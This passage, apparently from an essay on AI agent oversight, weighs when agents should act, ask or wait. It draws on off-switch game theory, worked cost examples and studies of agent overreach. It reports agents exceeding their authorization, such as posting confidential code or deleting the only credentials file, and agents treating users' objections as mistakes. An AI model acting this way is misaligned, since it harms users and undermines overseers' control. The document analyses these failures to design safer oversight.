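The slope π′ measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the action's real value, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is therefore most useful when the robot is unsure and the human judges actions well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Only the car knows what it should do, so it shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

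Tired reviewers make a different mistake by approving nearly everything. If a reviewer stops 14% of harmful actions and 3% of good ones, roughly the rates in the example of a reviewer at the keyboard, the gain in the table's example falls from 5 to about 0.4, before counting the reviewer's time.

An agent could misuse this reasoning. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) points out that an idealised robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain about what the human wants and considers the human irrational. A real agent that has misread a request will also be certain, and will take the user's objection for a mistake. Making agents more uncertain than the evidence warrants is a poor remedy, because they would then defer when they should act. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

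*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the game to repeated decisions. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and at the same time the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human can change the action only if the agent asked. Overman and Bayati prove that, if the two sides' incentives fit together in a particular way, an agent that benefits from acting more independently can't make the human worse off by doing so. In a simulated grid with patches of lava, the agent learned to ask near the lava and the human learned to oversee there. Designers can aim to meet the proof's condition on incentives, but the proof doesn't show that any commercial agent meets it.

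### An ordered procedure

An agent rarely has the values of p, H, B and c that the theory requires, but it can estimate them roughly by working through six questions.

1. **Did the user authorize this action?** If the user forbade it, the agent drops it. If the request doesn't clearly cover it, the agent asks and treats silence as a no. An expired veto window can't supply permission that the user never gave.
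2. **Who can undo it, and for how long?** If the user can easily undo the action and will probably notice a mistake in time, the agent can act and report. If nobody can undo it, H is the full loss.
3. **Who else does it affect?** Other people haven't agreed to the agent's mistakes, and the user often can't undo what they have seen or done. Either is a reason to ask.
4. **What does delay cost?** If it costs little, the agent can wait for an answer. If waiting does damage, the agent looks for the smallest reversible step that limits the damage.
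5. **Will the reviewer see a notice in time?** The window formula, 1 − e^(−T/m), gives an upper estimate. If the chance is low, a veto window adds delay and hardly any protection.
6. **Is there already a rule?** The agent always obeys a rule that forbids the action or requires approval. It follows a rule that allows the action unless the earlier answers turned up something the user probably didn't foresee.

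An agent should check for a rule only after asking who can undo the action. Following the rule "cancel anything under $15 a month" would have destroyed the photographs. An agent that has already asked who can undo the cancellation knows about the thirty-day limit and can see that the rule may not suit this account. Software should still enforce prohibitions before anything runs.

The second question can also lead the agent to choose a different action. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, dry runs and the recycle bin whenever the task permits. An agent that saves a draft often does most of the work and leaves the risky step to the user.

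### Four actions with numbers

Asking is better than acting when pdH, the average harm that the answer prevents, is larger than the cost of the question and the wait. This comparison leaves out false alarms, which should be rare when users judge their own affairs. The figures below are invented, with the user's time valued at $30 an hour.

#### Archiving mail

A user asks an agent to clear old newsletters out of an inbox, and the agent finds 200. The user still wants about 2% of them, or four, in view. Archived mail remains searchable, so the user can fix each mistake in a minute, which is worth 50 cents. If the agent asked first, the user would spend five minutes, worth $2.50, reading the list and would catch perhaps two of the four mistakes, saving $1. The agent should therefore archive the newsletters and tell the user it has done so.

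The agent should instead ask first if a mistake would cost more than $1.25. Archiving a message from someone who is waiting for a reply could easily cost more than that. The agent should also ask first if the user requested only suggestions, because archiving anything would then be overreach, even if every choice was right.

#### Permanently deleting files

An agent is about to delete 300 old video files to free space. There is a 1% chance that they include the only copy of something worth $2,000. The user would need three minutes, worth $1.50, to read the list and would spot the problem 60% of the time, so asking prevents an average loss of $12. The disk isn't full, so waiting does no harm. The agent should ask, and keep the files if nobody answers. Asking is worthwhile as long as the chance of a loss is above one in 800.

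When a file has a tested backup, the agent can proceed without asking, because restoring the file after a mistake takes only a few minutes. The agent has to check first that the backup exists. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes research by Yubin Qu and colleagues on overeager coding agents. The main example in that research is a clean-up in which Claude Code removed the only copy of a live system's credentials file.

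#### Emailing a client

A client wants a price by 5 p.m. At 3 p.m. the agent has a reply ready, but there is a 2% chance of a pricing mistake that would cost $3,000. The user is in meetings and checks messages about once an hour, so there is an 86% chance that they see the draft in time. If they don't, sending it anyway carries an expected loss of $60, while replying today instead of tomorrow is worth only $20, so the agent should hold the reply until the user approves it.

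If a day's delay would cost more than about $61, perhaps because the client would go elsewhere, the agent should send the email at 5 p.m. unless the user objects. It would still need the user's permission to write to clients on its own. With that permission, it could instead promise the client a price by the morning, which avoids most of the risk of both sending the email and waiting.

#### Isolating a hacked server

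At 3 a.m. an agent sees customer data leaving an online shop's server and estimates an 80% chance of a break-in. An intruder would do $5,000 of damage an hour, while disconnecting the server would cost $200 an hour in lost sales. The owner is asleep until seven. Over those four hours, waiting would cost $16,000 on average and disconnecting would cost $800. The agent should disconnect the server, keep phoning the owner and leave everything on the server intact.

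Disconnecting remains the better choice unless the chance of a break-in falls below 4% or the outage costs more than $4,000 an hour, as it might for a hospital's records. If the outage is that expensive, the agent should concentrate on waking someone. Disconnecting first would still be better during the day, with the owner at a desk and able to answer within two minutes, because waiting would cost an average of $133, while a needless ten-minute outage would cost $33.

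All this depends on the owner having authorized disconnection beforehand. If the agent must ask first and nobody answers at night, the rule causes the damage, much as the hard stop in Philadelphia delayed urgent treatment. Whoever sets up the agent should raise the question before an emergency.

| Action | Best choice | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Archive 200 newsletters | Act and report | A mistake costs more than $1.25 |
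| Permanently delete 300 files | Ask, and treat silence as no | A tested backup exists |
| Email a price to a client | Ask, and treat silence as no | A day's delay costs more than about $61 |
| Isolate a server at 3 a.m. | Act and phone the owner | The outage costs more than $4,000 an hour |

Proceed-unless-vetoed is the best choice only in the second version of the client email. It suits a fairly narrow set of actions, where a short wait does little harm but an indefinite one does a lot, and where the reviewer will probably see the notice.

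### Can agents judge this for themselves?

An agent should first determine whether the user authorized the action, and agents often get this wrong. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University, expands 44 real cases of overreach into 286 tasks. In one, a user lets an agent consult a forum about a programming error, and the agent posts the user's confidential code there. The researchers tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs, for 6,864 runs in all.

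The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high). In matched tasks, agents overreached more often under ordinary pressures, such as a vague instruction or a tempting file nearby, than under planted malicious instructions (23.5% against 17.6%).

The researchers built every task around a temptation, so the 19.2% isn't an estimate for everyday use. They also counted only the forbidden actions they had listed for each task, so they may have missed others. Still, the result shows that current agents can't reliably recognise the limits of a request when tempted to exceed them.

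Agents that consulted the user before finishing overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference persisted when Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the agent program, the reasoning effort and the type of task. But in 214 of the 313 runs in which the agent both overreached and asked something, it asked only after it had first overreached. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that asking after an irreversible action notifies the user but doesn't give them control.

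Early questions look much better. Of the 2,034 runs in which the agent asked something while still within its authority, only 99, or 5%, went on to overreach. This somewhat overstates the benefit of asking, since a run that overreaches at the first step can't be in that group. The user was also a model that always answered the agent and had instructions to refuse every forbidden action. In Yan's study, real people approved about 40% of the overreach they saw, so asking would probably help less in practice.

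Agents also have trouble noticing what they don't know. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) includes programming and database tasks with three to five gaps in each, such as a missing value or two contradictory instructions. An agent could fill a gap only by asking about it. These are the results for database queries, where a task counts as solved if the model succeeded at least once in three tries.

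| Model | Solved with everything supplied | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that addressed a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

On programming tasks, none of the four models solved more than 10% when it had to ask. The scoring is harsh, because missing one gap fails the whole task. An agent with an independent 90% chance of noticing each gap would find all of them in only about two thirds of tasks. The share of gaps that models asked about is therefore a fairer measure, but it is still low. All four date from early 2026 or before, and newer models may do better.

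This skill seems trainable. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking well-aimed questions, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. The gains carried over between database and programming tasks.

### Allowing changes only toward more asking

If agents misjudge their authority this often, they shouldn't decide for themselves when to skip a question. A simple safeguard is for the *principal* (the person or organisation the agent works for) to set a default for each kind of action. The agent may use its own judgement to ask even when the default lets it proceed, but it may never skip a question the default requires. Software can enforce the required questions.

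The one-way rule fits the evidence, since a needless question usually does less harm than an unauthorized deletion. It also stops an agent from deciding, like the car with the toddler, that its user isn't competent to object. But it prevents the agent from departing from a bad default when doing so would be right. The owner of the hacked server has to write the emergency exception in advance, and few people will think of every exception they need.

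A more serious objection is that extra questions make reviewers less reliable. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that too many requests can reduce safety and that an attacker could exploit this by flooding a reviewer. Anthropic's testers caught a much smaller share of dangerous commands late in a session than early in it. If fatigue caused that drop, an agent that sends fifty needless requests before an important one cuts the chance of a correct refusal by more than two thirds. Adding explanations may not help. A software practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said that following an agent's reasoning closely made them "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it.

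Asking first can look cautious for one action but be reckless over a whole day. The one-way rule therefore needs a limit on interruptions. When the agent reaches that limit, it must not proceed without approval. It should hold the remaining actions and submit them for approval together later. An attacker could then delay the work, but couldn't wear the reviewer down as easily.

#### Batching

Holding requests and presenting them together reduces the number of interruptions, but not the number of decisions. A list of 40 items with an "approve all" button may get less scrutiny than 40 separate prompts. Batching works better if the agent groups similar items, so the user can judge 38 newsletters at a glance and spend more time on the two personal letters.

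The best size for a batch depends on how much work a mistake spoils. Suppose the agent pauses for a check every k steps. Each step takes time t and goes wrong with a small probability e, each check takes time c, and a mistake spoils the work from that point until the next check. The average cost per step is roughly c/k for checking and ekt/2 for redoing work, and the total is lowest when

k = √(2c/(et))

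If a step takes 20 seconds, a check takes 10 seconds and 5% of steps go wrong, the agent should pause to check every four or five steps. An agent that is ten times as reliable should pause about every 14 steps, so it still needs about a third as many checks. This calculation applies only to work that somebody can redo, so an irreversible step needs its own check.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested a more detailed model of this kind with 48 people who supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. In earlier interviews, one participant had said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself." In the test, checks at calculated points reduced the time per task by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. Well-placed questions can therefore save time as well as prevent harm.

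#### Approving the plan

A user can also approve a plan once instead of each action in it. People seem to take plans more seriously, since Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than permission prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that approving individual actions is already showing strain. Its alternatives include reviewing plans, flagging irreversible actions, and letting people redirect an agent during a task.

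A plan leaves out details that matter. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a wrong value in a single command. Many questions also arise only after work begins. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the task description, it asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the database. Plan approval can replace most routine prompts, but the agent still has to stop when it finds something the plan didn't cover or reaches an irreversible step.

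#### Fewer and better questions

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) observes that models tend to ask generic, safe questions that yield little information. For example, a user can answer yes to "Shall I continue?" without telling the agent anything new. It is better to ask about the one fact that would change the action and to offer a few possible answers. Dong and colleagues restricted their agent to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions to keep the calculation manageable, and such questions are also quicker to answer.

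On the programming tasks, only 26% of Claude Opus 4.6's questions addressed a real gap, so a user would have answered about three useless questions for each useful one. Removing the useless ones would cut interruptions by nearly three quarters without taking any decision away from the user.
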